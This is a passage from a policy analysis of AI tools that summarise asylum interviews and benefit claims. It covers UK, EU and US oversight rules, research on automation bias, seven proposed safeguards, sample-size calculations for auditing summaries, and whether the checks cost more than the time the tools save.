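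Ministers do point to some oversight. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that all staff had taken a general course on AI, that caseworkers had been trained on the search tool before its release, and that the Home Office logs every question they put to it. In a second answer, he said a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the methods of the pilot studies. An auditor could take 200 of the logged questions, find the right passages in the country notes by hand, and count how often the tool's answer missed them. But the Home Office has stopped testing the search tool, and it plans no independent audit of either tool because they are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a reason to audit them now, since a design mistake is easiest to fix before thousands of decisions depend on it.

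The monthly quality check on asylum decisions assesses whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but it does not cover the summaries. A checker could therefore mark a decision down for overlooking an arrest without learning that the summary had left it out.

A news headline in October 2026 mentioned a possible watchdog inquiry. ICIBI, the office of the chief inspector of borders and immigration, lists 12 new inspections for 2026-27, and none is specifically about AI. Two, on how the system learns lessons and on how the Home Office reviews cases before an appeal, could still cover AI tools if inspectors chose to examine them.

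For now, most outside scrutiny comes from campaigners and two members of Parliament, who rely on written questions and information requests. By Illingworth's count, the Home Office refused five of ten such requests because answering would cost too much. Open Rights Group obtained the data protection assessments, but with parts blacked out. In *New report*, a press release about AI across the whole immigration system, the group complains that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests or redact documents.

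### The rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act is more specific than UK law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum claims. An agency that uses such a system will have to tell the people affected, assign trained staff to oversee it, and explain on request what part it played in a decision. The Act also requires the system's design to keep those staff aware of automation bias. Authorities must register these systems, but the public cannot see the entries for asylum systems.

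These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for benefits and asylum systems to 2 December 2027. Authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. An agency that buys a tool early can therefore run it for years before the rules apply in full.

The Act also exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it does only a "preparatory task" and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. Software that indexes or searches a file would probably qualify. A summary is harder to classify, because it prepares the decision but can also change it by leaving something out. If agencies decide for themselves that their summaries are merely preparatory, the tools that most need checking for omissions could avoid the high-risk rules.

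The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation to refuse a benefit might count if officials nearly always followed it, even if an official signed the letter. The ruling is less useful when a model only summarises a case and doesn't recommend an outcome.

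### The rules in the US

In the US, the main protection is the constitutional guarantee of due process. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that has not evaluated its AI system cannot know the system's risk of error, which *Mathews v. Eldridge* requires courts to weigh. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process and procurement rules, and is probably arbitrary under administrative law. They think lawsuits by a few refused claimants come too rarely and too late to control systems that handle claims so quickly.

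Federal staffing rules require civil servants hired on merit to decide claims for unemployment insurance and food stamps, while other rules push states to buy their technology from outside vendors. Nobody has clearly defined when a tool stops helping staff decide a claim and starts deciding it. During the pandemic, some states received up to 33 times their usual number of claims and had to choose between missing the legal deadlines and risking a breach of the staffing rules.

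Ho and colleagues want to replace this guesswork with measurement, and they sum up their view as "evaluation is due process". They show that this is feasible by auditing the chatbots that states offer to claimants and describing how the US tax agency evaluates its telephone help lines, which now include machine assistance. Even a simple test can find serious faults. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and a tester with a list of common questions would probably have caught the error.

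An evaluation can show that a system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, but it does not give a care worker the reasons she lost her claim or a chance to answer her manager's version of events. The hearings required by *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave individual claimants that chance. A benefits system needs such hearings for people who appeal, as well as evaluation to protect the many who never do.

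Federal agencies also have to follow guidance from the White House budget office. Its April 2025 memo replaced one from March 2024. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memo does not bind state agencies such as Colorado's. As in the EU, an agency can argue that a summary or a list of suggested questions is never the principal basis for a decision.

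### Why a human in the loop is not enough

All of these rules depend heavily on a person reviewing the model's work. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong outputs and override right ones. Worse, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame the frontline official when the system fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to submit that justification for public approval.

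In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers accepted many of the chatbot's planted errors and ignored some of its correct answers, which supports the first part of his argument. Other evidence is less discouraging. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that a caseworker might trust a colleague's summary just as readily as a model's, though it does not show that people check either kind of advice well.

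Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found, in one experiment, that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. In asylum work, a caseworker who already doubts claimants from one country might not question a summary that makes a claimant's account look weak. The Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because their experiment came soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to detect fraud in childcare benefits.

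Better design can make reviewers more careful. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested software that made people stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People then accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. An agency that chose software by asking staff what they liked might therefore pick the version that makes them least careful. The same method would have misled it in Colorado. In asylum work, the caseworker could note the main facts from memory after the interview, before opening the summary. If she noted two arrests and the summary mentions one, she would know to check that point.

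Green's objection is therefore strongest against agencies that assume their reviewers work well and never check. The number that matters is simple to write down:

*bad summaries that affect a decision = bad summaries × share that the reviewer misses*

If 15% of summaries are unfit for use and caseworkers miss 40% of those, 6% of claims go forward on a bad summary that nobody noticed. If caseworkers miss 90%, the figure rises to 13.5%. An agency can estimate how many bad summaries caseworkers miss by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many are caught. Airport X-ray machines already run a similar test, sometimes inserting the image of a weapon into a scan and recording whether anyone reports it. A benefits or asylum agency should use closed cases, so that no planted error can reach a real claimant, and mix them into ordinary training so that staff don't know which files are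 tests.

### Seven checks and what each would catch

No single safeguard deals with every fault that the tests of models have found. An agency that uses a model to summarise claims or recommend decisions would need something like this:

| Check | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The claimant sees the summary and can correct it | The summary leaves out a fact that only the claimant would miss |
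| Every line of the summary links to the transcript | The summary states something the claimant did not say |
| The agency runs repeated and counterfactual tests before release | The result depends on chance, a name or fluent English |
| Specialists check a random sample in live use, without knowing the result of the claim | The tool does worse on real claims, or on one group's claims, than it did in tests |
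| A named official decides and gives reasons | Nobody weighed the evidence, or nobody will answer for the result |
| A claimant can get a decision without the model | The model keeps repeating the same mistake |
| An independent body audits the system | The agency sets itself an easy standard or stops checking |

The first two work best together. Links alone do not reveal omissions, but software could use them to shade every sentence in the care worker's account that the earlier summary does not cite. The summary draws on five of her ten sentences. The other five contain the staffing cuts, the letters, the request for day shifts, the late mornings and her willingness to stay, which is nearly everything that bears on good cause. The adjudicator could read the shaded sentences in 20 seconds.

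Shading would help much less with an asylum interview, because a one-page summary leaves most of a 50-page transcript uncited. The claimant is a better check on that summary. A claimant who was arrested twice will notice if it mentions only one arrest. The agency would have to give her the summary in a language she reads, or have an interpreter read it to her, and allow a week or two for a reply. This need not lengthen the wait, since most claims already sit in a queue after the interview.

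Asking claimants for corrections has risks. Claimants with lawyers will send better corrections. A caseworker may also take a new detail as a sign that the claimant is embellishing her story, as some claimants will. The agency should therefore record whether each correction was already in the transcript. If it was, the model made the mistake, and the correction is no evidence of whether the claimant is honest. The agency also should not treat silence as agreement, because a claimant who is ill or has moved may never see the letter.

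Before release, the agency would run each test file several times, then again with a changed name or less fluent wording, and compare how often the result changes with how often it changes after harmless rewording. It should set the pass mark before it sees the results. The barristers found no public statement of how accurate the Home Office thinks its summaries need to be, and they quote the government's AI unit on how awkward the question is. If a human summary counts as perfect by definition, no tool can beat it. A fairer method is to have two experienced caseworkers separately list the facts that matter in each transcript, then score the model's summary and a colleague's summary against the facts that appear on both lists. The agency would then know whether the model leaves out more than people do, which the asylum pilots did not measure.

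Naming a responsible official achieves little unless the official's reasons come from the evidence. Decision letters should cite the transcript or the documents, never the summary, so that whoever writes them has to open the source. The tool also needs an owner, a senior official who can suspend it and must do so if its failure rate passes a published limit. This is a gap in the UK, where Tuckett's inspectors struggled to establish who was responsible for the quality of asylum decisions. The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to earn one of the top two quality scores, but had missed that target for more than two years.

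Martin and colleagues warned that letting many people opt out could force an agency to run two systems. For summaries, a route without the model would add little expense, because caseworkers would read the transcript without the model's help, as they all did until recently. Such a route matters more for appeals. The person who reconsiders a refusal should start from the evidence and not see the model's summary or recommendation until she has formed a view, so that an omission that misled the first official doesn't also mislead her.

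An auditor would need the prompts, the model's version history, the logs and the right to choose which files to examine. The Home Office has refused to publish its prompt because it worries about cyber security and abuse, which the barristers find hard to understand. Publishing the prompt could help someone hide instructions in a document, but that is no reason to keep it from an inspector who can read it in confidence. An auditor should also look at what the agency counts as a failure, because few people inside a department under pressure have an interest in pointing out problems with that standard. In the Home Office's live checks, a summary can score badly for leaving out important facts and still pass.

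Not every tool needs all seven. Software that turns a scanned letter into searchable text needs little more than an accuracy test. For Colorado's suggested questions, the agency could leave out the claimant's review, since she sees the questions anyway, and focus on whether the model keeps missing the same topics. The full set suits tools that shape what the decider knows about a person or recommend a decision.

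### How many summaries to check

The 203 live asylum summaries that specialists checked are far too few to show whether the tool fails some claimants more than others. Suppose that 9% of summaries are bad when the claimant speaks one language and 15% when the claimant speaks another. To find a gap between two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, an agency needs roughly this many checked cases in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

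The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, meaning the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the chance of finding the gap if it is real. Then:

*n = 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 456*

So the agency has to check about 460 summaries in each language, or 920 in all. If the Home Office's 203 had happened to split evenly between the two languages, the test would have had only about one chance in four of finding the gap. Larger gaps are much easier to find:

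| Failure rate in the first group | In the second group | Checks needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12% | About 1,640 |
| 9% | 15% | About 460 |
| 9% | 20% | About 160 |
| 9% | 25% | About 85 |

The agency has to sample each language separately. If only 2% of claimants speak a language, a plain random sample would need about 23,000 checks to include 460 of its speakers. For the rarest languages there may never be 460 claims, in which case the agency will have to check every one and accept that it can detect only large gaps.

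Testing many groups at once also produces false alarms. With ten separate comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A stricter level of 0.5% for each comparison brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the number of checks needed in each group from 460 to about 775. Fewer checks are needed if the first round is treated as a search and a fresh sample is then drawn for any language that appears to have a problem.

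This oversight works only if the agency records who its claimants are. In 2023, inspectors recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on vulnerability and on protected characteristics such as sex, race and disability, so that it could see how its policies affected different groups. That recommendation was still open when inspectors returned in 2025. The interview language is a sensible place to start, since it at least should be easy to find in the file.

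### Whether the checks cost more than the tool saves

To find omissions, a specialist has to read the whole transcript, which takes a little over an hour, and then compare it with the summary. At 90 minutes each, 920 checks take 1,380 hours, somewhat less than one person's working year. Each summary reportedly saves 23 minutes, so caseworkers would have to use 3,600 of them to save as much time as the checks take.

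The other checks cost something too. Suppose an agency summarises 30,000 interviews a year, one claimant in five sends a correction that takes 15 minutes to deal with, one in ten opts out, and testing and audits take 1,500 hours:

| | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Saved on reading | 23 |
| Sampling in live use | −2.8 |
| Claimants' corrections | −3 |
| Opt-outs, who lose the saving | −2.3 |
| Testing and audit | −3 |
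| Left | About 12 |

On these invented figures, about half of the time saved remains, before accounting for interpreters. The result depends heavily on scale, because sampling and audits take about the same total time however many claims there are. With 5,000 interviews a year, these alone would take about 35 minutes per case, far more than the tool saves. A small agency would do better to share its tests with other agencies that use the same tool, or to choose a tool that needs less checking.

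The duty to read the transcript is the larger threat to the time saved. The barristers suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summaries instead. If the Home Office enforced full and careful reading, much of the 23 minutes saved would probably disappear, and a quicker sampling method would not restore it.

The barristers suggest a tool that labels the transcript instead of rewriting it. It might mark paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as concerning torture, and the caseworker would read the claimant's own words there. Like a summary, this index can miss a relevant paragraph, so it would still need tests and sampling. But it cannot misstate what the claimant said, it leaves the caseworker no summary to correct, and it makes the full reading quicker without replacing it. Although it would probably save less time than a summary that caseworkers trusted, it looks like the better choice for claims where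 a mistake can send someone back to danger.

Any comparison of costs should also include appeals. The barristers cite a newspaper report that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If a caseworker's time costs £26 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per summary are worth about £10, so one extra appeal for every 400 summaries would cancel the saving. The Home Office would find such a small increase very hard to detect unless it recorded which appeals depended on a fact that the summary had left out.
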